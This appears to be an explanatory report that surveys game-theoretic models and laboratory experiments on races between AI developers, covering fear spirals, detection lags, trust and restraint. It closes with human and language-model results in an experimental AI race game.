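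Some conflicts over AI may have this one-sided form from the start. In the model of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state may gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The weaker state may have good reason to be afraid, but the stronger state knows its rival's preferences, so their fears can't escalate in the way Baliga and Sjöström describe.

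Another obstacle is a developer that would hold back even if it knew its rival was building. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model excludes such developers, but *The Hobbesian Trap* allows them. If costs range evenly from 0 up to some maximum above *d*, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the share of developers that build is μ divided by (maximum − *d* + μ). With a maximum of 12, a sixth of developers would never build, and the share that does build is 20%. With a maximum of 10.5, fewer than 5% would never build, but that is enough to cut the share that builds from 100% to 50%.

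Reassurance spreads in the same way as fear. If a rival might be one that never builds, the most reluctant of the other developers can hold back, which reassures slightly less reluctant ones. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes both spirals. It also shows how reputations matter when one developer is known to be more aggressive on average, but the two happen to have equal costs of building. If only one of them builds, it will be the one with the more peaceful reputation, because it has more reason to fear its rival.

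### When both developers face the same unknown

In these examples, developers are uncertain about each other, but they may also be uncertain about something that affects them both, such as how dangerous the technology is. Economists study this with global games, in which each player sees the true payoffs with some error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, even very small errors can leave only one outcome.

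Suppose building costs both developers the same amount, but each has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that cost. As before, μ is 0.5 and *d* is 10. Whatever its rival does, a developer does best to build if the cost is below 0.5 and to hold back if it is above 10. If both developers knew that the cost was, say, 4, and each knew that the other knew, they could end up either racing or holding back.

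When estimates are private, a developer whose estimate is just above 0.5 thinks its rival's is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees a nearly 50% chance that the rival is certain to build. At 50%, building is the better choice at any cost up to 5.25, so this developer builds. A developer with a slightly higher estimate can reason the same way about this one, and the race spreads upwards. A developer whose estimate is just below 10 sees a nearly 50% chance that its rival is certain to hold back, so it holds back too, and restraint spreads downwards. The two processes meet at 5.25, so both developers build when their estimates are below that and hold back when they are above it.

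Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through a similar example with two investors. They observe that players can reach the right answer without following all this reasoning if they treat their rival's choice as a coin toss. In a symmetric game like this one, the action that does best against a coin toss is called risk-dominant.

Both theories predict a race if the cost is 4, but they differ if it is 7. In the global game, a developer that estimates the cost at 7 can infer that its rival's estimate is also close to 7, so both hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's example with evenly distributed costs, a developer with a cost of 7 builds, because it can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own.

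The global game also applies to the danger of a catastrophe. In one version of the previous section's small model, the second system finished is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as the first. With the payoffs used there, each developer does best to race whatever its rival does if the danger is below 10%, and to hold back whatever its rival does if the danger is above about 22%. Between those levels, if both developers know exactly how large the danger is, they could both race or both hold back. If each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, they race when the danger is below about 13% and hold back when it is higher. Evidence that raised both developers' estimates from 12% to 15% would therefore end the race without any agreement.

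Small errors don't always help, since they also produce races that the developers could have avoided if the facts had been common knowledge. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) likewise found that minor misperceptions can be enough to stop states from cooperating.

### Which theory fits AI developers better?

AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström suggested in 2009 that independent costs suit cases where players are unsure of each other's basic attitude to conflict, while related costs suit a contest over a shared resource of unknown value, such as an oil field. The danger of advanced AI and the profits from it are shared unknowns. Developers are also unsure of their rivals' attitudes, including how badly a company's leaders want to win and how much risk they will accept.

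Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model fits better on the whole. The prediction that players choose the risk-dominant action is most reliable when their errors are so small that each is almost certain of the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström consider such near-certainty implausible in many conflicts, and it seems implausible here. Researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and a company's spending and public statements don't reveal whether it would continue if its rivals stopped. Capabilities are also hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that rivals will probably disagree about how much it shifts power between them. Fudenberg and Koh add that companies often keep their most advanced systems private before deploying them.

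Global games have another weakness when much of the evidence is public. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge the criticism that the single outcome depends on how precise private information is compared with public information. If players rely mainly on information they all share, both outcomes can become possible again. This criticism applies to AI developers because they see the same published test results and use each other's released products.

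In the global game, if a developer becomes more worried because of evidence that its rival has also seen, it has some reason to think the rival is more worried too. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model leaves this out because it assumes independent costs, so one developer's change of heart is never evidence about another's. A realistic model would combine a shared danger with large private differences in motive, which their 2009 model allows.

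It is harder to say whether the multiplier condition holds for AI developers. Wide uncertainty about motives makes it more likely to hold. But the condition also requires developers to believe a rival could have almost any degree of eagerness, with no gap just above the dominant types, and it requires that no developer would rather fall behind than build. A few prominent companies that have watched each other for years may not be that uncertain. The model therefore explains well how a race could become inevitable among developers that mostly don't want one, but it doesn't establish that the present race is inevitable.

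### When weapons accumulate

Baliga and Sjöström's players choose only once, but real arms races and the contest in AI go on for years, and each side's earlier building still counts. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that can each build one unit of arms per period and then decide whether to attack. Arms never wear out. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, and the loser is eliminated.

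Suppose *m* is 1.5. If both states have two units, a state that builds a third while the other does nothing can attack and win, since 3 is 1.5 times 2. If both have three, building a fourth gives an advantage of only 4 to 3, which isn't enough. So two states that start with nothing build three times and stop. More generally, they stop at the first whole number above 1/(*m* − 1), which is 6 units each if *m* is 1.2 and 11 if *m* is 1.1. If *m* is 1, they never stop.

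In the basic version of this race, each state arms because it knows that the other would gain by conquering an unarmed neighbour. Uncertainty about motives does not drive the race. If conquest were worth too little to cover the cost of arming, neither state would arm. The race is still partly defensive, because both states would be better off if they could bind themselves not to arm.

Low levels of arms are harder to sustain when arms accumulate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can hold back because it knows that if it cheats, the other will punish it in later rounds. In Fearon's model, a state that has lost a war can't punish anyone, so promises to retaliate cannot hold arms below the stable level. If reaching that level would cost too much, the two states may prefer to fight at the start.

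But in Fearon's model, accumulation also eventually ends the race. Fear declines as both sides build, because one more unit makes less difference to a large arsenal than to a small one. In the 2004 model, fear either spreads to everyone or stops spreading early.

Fearon also considers a race between a greedy state and one that wants only security. The security-seeking state can be expected to build more, since it has to deter an attack, while the greedy state gains nothing from a costly army it can't use. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, there is a 98.6% chance that the security-seeking state builds one unit, the greedy state builds none, and the race ends peacefully, and about a 0.2% chance of war. Heavy spending is therefore poor evidence that a state is aggressive, and the same caution applies to AI companies.

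The rest of the analogy with AI is looser. A company can't conquer its rival, so the nearest equivalent to a successful attack is a lead large enough to shut the rival out of the market for good. For countries, it would be a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon's race ends because each extra unit matters less as arsenals grow, which may not be true of AI. If better systems speed up the development of their successors, a small lead could become more valuable as the technology advances, and there might be no level at which both sides could safely stop.

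The stopping point also depends on how quickly each side notices what the other is doing. A period in Fearon's model is the time a state has to build before its rival can see it and respond. If *m* is 1.5 and that time doubles, each state builds twice as much per period and must accumulate the equivalent of 6 units instead of 3 before it can stop. Fearon therefore suggests that arms control may be more useful for improving monitoring than for agreeing on lower arms levels that neither side could safely keep to.

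## How do transparency and trust decide whether developers stop?

Fearon's states could stop arming sooner if each saw quickly what the other was building. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study the same issue for two firms whose progress puts both at risk of disaster. They ask whether the firms would stop if each could see the other stop, and how late news or suspicion that the other would never stop changes the result. Faster news usually helps the firms stop, but in one range of distrust it makes stopping impossible.

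### Two firms and an unknown threshold

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent in the race. A firm that stops cannot restart. It keeps earning from the technology it has already built, but its profit falls if its rival continues, because each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

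While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, and depends only on how far the leader has got. It is as if the technology became catastrophic at some unknown level, which only a firm breaking new ground could reach. If one firm stops and the other continues, the danger is therefore no lower, but it disappears once both have stopped.

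The disaster rate, λ, measures the danger. If λ stays at 1, a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, and if it stays at 0.2, after five. The firms know λ, care only about profit, and discount future profit at a rate *r*.

### Where the race ends if everyone can see

Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops. One more small step then raises all of a firm's future profits by some proportion, but it might destroy them. A step that raises profits by 0.8% is worth taking if it carries a 0.5% risk of disaster, but not if the risk is 1%.

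As the technology advances, it reaches a level at which the risk of one more step is as large as the proportional gain, even for a firm that is tied with its rival and expects the rival to stand still. Fudenberg and Koh prove by backward induction, working out the last decision first, that the race goes no further than this level.

1. Suppose that one firm has already stopped and the other reaches the ceiling alone. Its rival is standing still, so one more step risks at least as much as it gains, and each later step is worse. The firm stops.
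2. Now suppose that both firms reach the ceiling. If either stops, the other sees it, finds itself in the position just described, and stops too. Each firm can therefore end the whole race, and all the danger, by stopping.
3. The best that a firm could hope for by going on is that its rival would stand still while it advanced. Even then it would lose by going on. If the rival advances too, the firm does worse still, so it prefers to stop at the ceiling.

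The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. Each firm knows that if it stops, the remaining firms will face the same choice with one fewer competitor, and so on until the last one stops.

There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh call this the monopolist's stopping point. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, and may increase it. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist, and goes at least as far. The two firms also cannot plan to stop together below the floor, because each would gain by waiting for the other to stop and then continuing alone.

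One of their examples shows how far apart these levels can be. A firm's progress increases the value of its market at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, progress also wins customers from the rival, which adds another 0.5. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of technology. The ceiling is where the disaster rate reaches 0.8.

| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster on the way |
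|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms' profits, if they could agree on a common limit | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor (monopolist's stopping point) | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

The best common limit is below the floor, so the firms don't stop there in any equilibrium. When both firms advance together, neither wins customers from the other, so the only gain is the 0.3 from a more valuable market. But if both were about to stop at 1.01, either could profit by continuing alone. Perfect transparency guarantees that the race ends, but possibly long after both firms would have wanted to stop.

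The two firms either both stop at the ceiling or stop at different levels below it. In this example, if everyone expects a particular firm to stop first, that firm waits until the ceiling and the other stops with it. If a technical lead wins customers much more easily, the first firm stops earlier and its rival continues for a while. Fiercer competition for customers also raises the ceiling. If the gain from taking customers were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be 4.68, and if it were zero, the ceiling and the floor would both fall to 1.01.

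### When a stop takes time to notice

The ceiling depends on step 2, in which one firm stops and its rival responds immediately. If there is a detection lag, the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random lag, which averages 1/ω if the detection rate is ω. The firm doesn't learn when the rival stopped, and until it hears something, it can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

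To isolate the effect of the lag, they use a case in which the firms are already past the ceiling and the disaster rate λ is constant. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Because λ is greater than α, both firms would stop immediately if detection were instant. With a lag, a firm still stops as soon as it learns its rival has.

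| What happens | Value to a firm, per unit of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) |
| It stops first, and its rival stops on learning of it | (1 + ω/*r*)/(ω + *r* + λ + β) |
| Its rival has just stopped, and it stops on learning of it | (1 + ω/*r*)/(ω + *r* + λ − α) |
| Both stop now | 1/*r* |

In the second row, the firm's profit shrinks at the rate β while its rival races on, and the disaster could strike at any time. News gets through at the rate ω, and from then on the firm's profit is safe. Stopping first is worth more than racing forever if

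ω > *r*α/(λ − α + β).

With *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this critical rate is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 time units. (These values break a condition stated in the paper, that *r* be greater than α − β, but all four values in the table remain finite.)

Below the critical rate, a firm does best to race if it expects its rival to race until the rival hears that the firm has stopped. Both firms racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain and both lose everything. Both stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so the race is self-fulfilling.

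Above the critical detection rate, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the critical rate is exact in this simplified case. For more general profits and risks, they prove only that every race ends if detection exceeds a higher rate. With the same numbers, that rate would be about 18 instead of 1/15, so the general guarantee requires much faster detection than the example needs.

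When the rival learns of a stop after a mean lag of 15 units of time, and a disaster arrives after one unit on average while the race continues, the chance that the rival hears of the stop before a disaster is only 1 in 16. Stopping first is still worthwhile, because a firm's value is 10 once both have stopped and only 1.18 if both race forever.

Under the formula, a more dangerous technology also lets firms tolerate slower news. Stopping is easier to sustain because danger reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, the longest tolerable mean lag would fall from 15 units to 7. Greater danger has this effect only if the firms recognize it, since their decisions depend on the risk they believe they face. Doubling the discount rate would halve the longest tolerable mean lag, because the reward for stopping first comes only later.

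### The temptation to stop second

Fast detection ends the race, but each firm would rather be the second to stop, because the first loses ground to its rival until the rival learns that it has stopped and stops too. With the numbers above, the two positions compare as follows.

| Mean detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 1.94 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
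| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 |

Stopping second is always better than stopping first, so each firm waits for the other to stop, even though both want the race to end. Economists call this a war of attrition.

Neither firm has reason to wait long for the other to stop first, because both lose by racing on and the gain from stopping second is small. With these numbers, each firm loses about 7.5, in the table's units, for every unit of time they both keep racing. When the mean lag is 0.1, stopping second is worth 0.63 more than stopping first, which would justify waiting only about 0.08 units of time. When the lag is 0.01, the advantage is 0.07 and would justify waiting only about 0.01. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the expected distance by which the race passes the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the mean lag, so halving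 a short lag roughly halves this limit.

This result depends on each firm being sure that the other will stop once it hears the news. If a firm doubts that, waiting also protects it from being the only one to stop.

### When the rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type", which never stops, whatever its rival does. This type behaves like the dominant types of the previous section. Neither firm knows the other's type. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, which is the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it is not. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance that the rival is rational, and odds of 0.09 mean a chance of about 8%.

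Two rational firms can stop together at a moment both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. These two ways of stopping require different amounts of trust. When stopping together requires less, there are three zones. With the same numbers as before and a detection rate of 0.5, the zones are as follows.

- **Low trust:** the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9%. A firm won't stop even at a moment when every rational firm is supposed to, because it would probably be stopping alone. Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
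- **Medium trust:** the chance is between about 9% and 17%. Rational firms stop together if each expects the other to, but neither will go first. Racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- **High trust:** the chance is above about 17%. Stopping first pays even if the rival would otherwise race until it heard the news, so racing forever can no longer be what rational firms are sure to do.

High trust doesn't rule out disaster. If the rival really is a crazy type, the race continues whatever the rational firm does. Even two rational firms may both keep racing forever. The chance of this is at most (threshold ÷ odds)², where the threshold is the lowest odds that count as high trust and the odds are the actual odds that the rival is rational. At a detection rate of 0.5, the threshold is 0.21, so the limit is about 4% at even odds but close to 100% when the odds are only just above 0.21.

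These firms can stop despite far more distrust than the developers in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a 6% chance of facing a dominant type was enough to make everyone race. In this model, if detection is slow, two rational firms can stop together even when each is 93% sure that the other will never stop. One reason is that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. Another is that this model, like Kydd's, has no moderately eager types through which fear could spread.

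### When faster detection backfires

Faster detection makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also makes it less risky to ignore an agreed stopping time and wait for proof that the rival has kept to it. Waiting years for that proof carries a large risk of disaster, while waiting a few days lets the firm find out whether its rival is rational at little risk. If every rational firm waits, however, none of them stops, and so none gets the proof it is waiting for.

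The table shows what each choice is worth when the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09.

| | Detection rate 0.25 | Detection rate 1 | Detection rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lag | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stop at the agreed moment | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof that the rival stopped then | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, with no agreed moment | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

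With a mean lag of 4, a firm does better by stopping at the agreed moment than by waiting for proof, so rational firms can stop together. With a lag of 1, a firm does better by waiting, so they can't stop together. Stopping first is also still worse for a firm than racing forever, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of 0.5, a firm gains by stopping first.

Once the detection rate rises past about 0.43, rational firms can no longer stop jointly, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only past about 1.79. Better monitoring that shortened the mean detection lag from 4 time units to 1 would therefore turn a race that rational firms could have ended into one that they couldn't. Even at a rate of 2, the upper bound on the chance that two rational firms both race forever is still 90%.

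These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for AI companies. With them, faster detection can do this kind of harm only if the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping breaks down, so there is no gap between the two. Below about 5%, no detection rate is fast enough to make a firm stop first.

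Faster detection can backfire even when firms mostly trust each other, because the range of trust where this happens depends heavily on the other numbers. If the technology is less dangerous and the firms are less patient, with λ at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5 while α and β stay the same, faster detection can backfire when each firm thinks the other is between 65% and 78% likely to be rational. At odds of 2.5, or about 71%, joint stopping breaks down once the mean lag falls below 1.8 units, but stopping first doesn't pay until the lag falls below 0.8. Between those two lags, the firms can't sustain joint stopping and neither gains by stopping first.

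Improving monitoring is harmful only when the improvement is partial and trust is too low for either firm to stop first. Slow monitoring supports a joint stop only because it makes waiting for proof so dangerous, and racing forever remains an equilibrium too. A joint stop also requires both firms to expect it at the same moment, and the model leaves out how they would come to expect this. Monitoring that is fast enough for one firm to stop first and the other to follow avoids this problem.

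### If the danger outlasts the race

In the basic model, the danger vanishes once both firms stop. This assumption fits a disaster that strikes during development, such as a new system starting to improve itself beyond anyone's control. It fits less well for AI that enables people to build a deadly pathogen, which Fudenberg and Koh also mention in their August version, because that danger remains if the finished system stays available.

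They therefore examine a version in which the disaster rate stays at the highest level that the race has reached. Stopping no longer removes the danger and only prevents it from growing. A firm level with its rival now stops when the proportional gain from one more step is no greater than

λ′/(*r* + λ),

where λ′ is the amount by which one more unit of technology raises the disaster rate.

This reverses the effect of danger on the race. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and one more unit of technology permanently adds 0.1 to the disaster rate. If the disaster rate is already 0.1, the formula gives 0.5, so a firm whose proportional gain is 0.3 stops. If the rate is already 0.9, the formula gives 0.1, and the same firm carries on because it is so likely to lose its future profits anyway that it has little to protect by stopping.

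The earlier example with a ceiling of 3.47 no longer has one, even if each firm sees the other perfectly. Its disaster rate grows at 0.4 per unit of technology, so the value of the formula stays below 0.4, while the gain for firms that are level is 0.8. In the constant-risk example used for detection lags, one more step adds no danger, so neither firm has any reason to stop.

Transparency and trust therefore achieve much less if most of the danger comes from systems that already exist. The firms would need some way to reduce that danger after stopping, such as safety research or withdrawing the systems, but the basic model doesn't include one.

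### If both firms add to the danger

The basic model also counts only the leader's technology, but two firms at the frontier might create more danger than one. In July, Fudenberg and Koh suggested that this could weaken the case for stopping, because a firm that drops out makes the race safer for the one that remains, which might then go further.

By August, Fudenberg and Koh had proved that there is still a ceiling under perfect monitoring, but that it depends on the danger one firm creates by racing alone. If each firm in the earlier example contributes half the disaster rate, a lone firm faces a rate that starts at 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 5.20. Backward induction still works, because the last firm eventually stops and the others can foresee it. But the last firm stops later, after more danger has built up.

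This proof assumes instant detection and no crazy types. The paper does not show how shared danger would change the critical detection rate or the trust zones.

### If a firm can start again

The assumption that stopping is permanent is probably the hardest to accept in the case of AI. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure could be so costly that a firm would in effect have left the race. That may be true of a company that dissolves its research group, but one that only pauses training keeps its computers, staff and existing systems, and could resume within days.

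If firms can restart, the proof of the ceiling no longer holds, because it assumes that firms stop for good. In July, the two economists pointed out that the threat of a restart could either sustain a race beyond the ceiling or support an early stop that would otherwise have been impossible.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, and it lasts until safety research catches up, even during a pause. Instead of stopping for good, the firms can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

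Suppose that *g* is 0.5, α is 2, β is 1 and *r* is 3, and that the disaster rate is 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both firms start level with safety, pacing and racing forever are both equilibria, worth 0.40 and 0.34 to each firm respectively. The firms can sustain pacing if each plans to match the speed of safety research until the other breaks away, and then to race forever. The threat is believable because, at this level of danger, racing is the best response to a rival that races. Pacing is possible only if the disaster rate is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Faster safety research lowers this minimum because firms then give up less by keeping to its speed.

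Pacing also depends on how long a firm takes to see its rival's technology. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can see this technology only when the rival deploys it. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead in secret and keep it even after its rival starts to race. With the numbers above, pacing survives if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 time units. If the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.09. At a rate of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would rather keep to the safe speed even if it could race unobserved.

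In this version, shorter delays can only help, and a firm could benefit from revealing its internal progress before deployment. But racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so shortening it makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

The September model also leaves out crazy types, so it can't show whether faster detection can still backfire when firms are able to restart. Any backfire would probably be weaker. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the agreed moment and finds its rival still racing permanently loses its place. If a firm that wrongly trusted its rival could resume, it would lose only the ground its rival gained before it found out, and faster detection would reduce that loss.

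## How do people and AI models behave in experimental AI races?

In the models so far, firms can work out their best response and will follow it. Experiments show how real people behave when their earnings depend on a rival's choices. In the experiment that most resembles an AI race, participants reacted to their rival's last move but hardly at all to how dangerous racing was. Simpler laboratory games show that groups with identical payoffs can end up either racing or holding back.

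### An AI race for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each of the 340 people who finished played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5, and then saw each other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

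Unsafe development also earned more points in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The company that had gone furthest won a much larger prize of 100 points, worth £2. Companies that tied got 50 points each.

At the end of the race, a company that won or tied could lose everything it had earned, while a company that finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of losing everything was the share of the company's rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner that had chosen unsafe development in half of its rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

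Suppose each company must either always play safe or always play unsafe. Over nine rounds, two safe companies earn 9 points each and split the prize, for a total of 59 each. If one of them played unsafe instead, it would win outright and earn 121.6 if it escaped the setback, but its expected score would be below 59 if the cap were above about 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns only 5.4, while an unsafe one ties and earns 68 if it escapes the setback. Playing unsafe is then better on average unless the cap is above about 92.1%. When the cap is between 51.5% and 92.1%, both companies playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria, so the game is a stag hunt.

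| One company's expected points | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It alone is always unsafe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Only its rival is always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe play is better if the chance of an unsafe rival is below | Never better | 32% | 97% |

Under the 10% cap, two companies that both race earn slightly more than two that both play safe. Under the 90% cap, a company should play safe unless it is almost certain that its rival won't.

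But participants could change course during the race, which makes unconditional restraint easy to exploit. A company that plays unsafe once and then safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival that always plays safe, so it takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, it runs only a 10% risk and can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. With these added, always playing safe is never an equilibrium. Racing is the only equilibrium under the 10% and 60% caps. Under the 90% cap, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy, partly because losing becomes attractive. Against a rival that always races, a player who starts safe and then copies stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 points without risk, while racing from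 the start would be worth 6.8.

### What the participants did

With a cap of either 60% or 90%, always playing safe and always playing unsafe are both equilibria, but participants as a whole settled on neither. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development about 56% of the time under each cap. At that rate, a winner under the 90% cap had an even chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher cap would make people play more safely, but it did not. Under the 10% cap, which they added later, the rate was 64%. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other traits. Willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict who would play unsafe.

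The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a participant had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after the rival made a safe move, the chance after an unsafe move was about 70%. A self-fulfilling race requires this pattern, but participants may have been imitating or punishing their rivals instead of defending themselves. The researchers did not record what participants expected their rivals to do before each move. The link is less than half as strong, and just short of statistical significance, in a regression that accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play.

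The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies had played safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each participant's first move. After a participant's own unsafe move, the relationship tended to reverse, and those in front were more likely to play unsafe again.

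In this game, it is hard to tell whether people's choices reflect their position in the race or their temperament. Only unsafe moves open a gap, so the company that is behind is always the one that has played unsafe less often. People who fall behind because they are cautious, and then stay cautious, will hide any general tendency to take risks when losing. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns came from exploratory analyses and do not establish cause and effect.

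### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Economists have much more evidence on ordinary stag hunts, in which two people choose once and then usually move on to another partner. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants, who could not communicate. It also reported new experiments with students at Brown University. The students saw only numbered options, but their payoffs had the same structure as those of a developer choosing between holding back and building.

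Behavior depended most on a game's limit, the highest probability of the other player building at which holding back is still the better choice. In the stag hunt described at the start, the limit is 37%. In the main new experiment, students played 16 games at once, with limits from 9% to 76%, and had a new partner in each of 15 rounds. Five of the games show the pattern.

| Holding back pays if the chance of the other building is below | Held back in round 1 | Held back in round 15 |
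|---|---|---|
| 9% | 40% | 9% |
| 33% | 44% | 10% |
| 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 57% | 63% | 57% |
| 76% | 84% | 97% |

The stag hunt described at the start falls between the second and third rows. Nearly half of the students held back at first in the games in those two rows, but experience moved them towards the worse equilibrium, and after 15 rounds only 10% to 20% held back.

The result was very different when students played one game at a time. In the game with the 38% limit, the share holding back rose with experience to a high level. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the complexity of playing 16 games explained the difference, but students behaved much the same in a more complicated single game as in the simple one. How people play one game seems to depend on the other games they are playing.

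These results count against the theory that players choose the risk-dominant action, the one that does best against an opponent equally likely to build or hold back. In the earlier experiments, some sessions ended with everyone holding back even though building was risk-dominant. In the new experiment, holding back was risk-dominant in the game with the 57% limit, yet the share holding back rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. The students in those two sessions had the same payoffs and came from the same university, so the difference between the sessions is direct evidence of a self-fulfilling outcome.

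Players do better when they keep the same partner. In a 2001 experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60% chose the cooperative option in the first round if they knew they would stay with their partner, compared with 30% if partners changed. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) reports a longer game with more than 600 participants, in which pairs could invest in a joint task and then had to decide whether to risk attempting it. Most pairs coordinated on the task, but only 43% got everything they could out of it, because many invested too little. Leading AI developers face the same few rivals year after year, so experiments with fixed pairs are the better comparison.

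A bad start can also have lasting effects. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* assigned players' histories at random and found that a history of the worse equilibrium makes the better one harder to reach, though by less than earlier studies had implied. In those studies, part of the apparent effect came from differences in attitudes to risk between the players who got stuck and those who didn't.

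### What happens in larger groups

Several companies are developing the most advanced AI, which makes restraint harder to sustain if one defector can ruin it. In the stag hunt described at the start, a developer needs to be 63% sure that its rival will hold back. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs to be 63% sure that all four will hold back, which means being about 89% sure of each.

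In the best-known group experiment, by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7. Their pay depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The groups quickly fell to everyone choosing 1, while pairs who kept the same partner reached the outcome where both chose 7.

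*When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that later researchers found the same slide in groups as small as six. It also describes two ways larger groups can do better. In groups of five and seven, first-round choices depended less on group size than on how many low choices it took to reduce everyone's pay. A pause that could continue despite one or two holdouts might therefore be much easier to start than one that needed everybody. Groups could also keep cooperating as they grew if they began small, cooperated successfully and then added members who knew that history.

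Devetag and Ortmann concluded that failure to reach the better equilibrium is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. That seems too optimistic for games without communication. Much of their case rests on experiments in which players could talk, and Dal Bó and colleagues later found that players who couldn't often failed to reach the better equilibrium.

### Language models in the same race

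In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. Each model played against a copy of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
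| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

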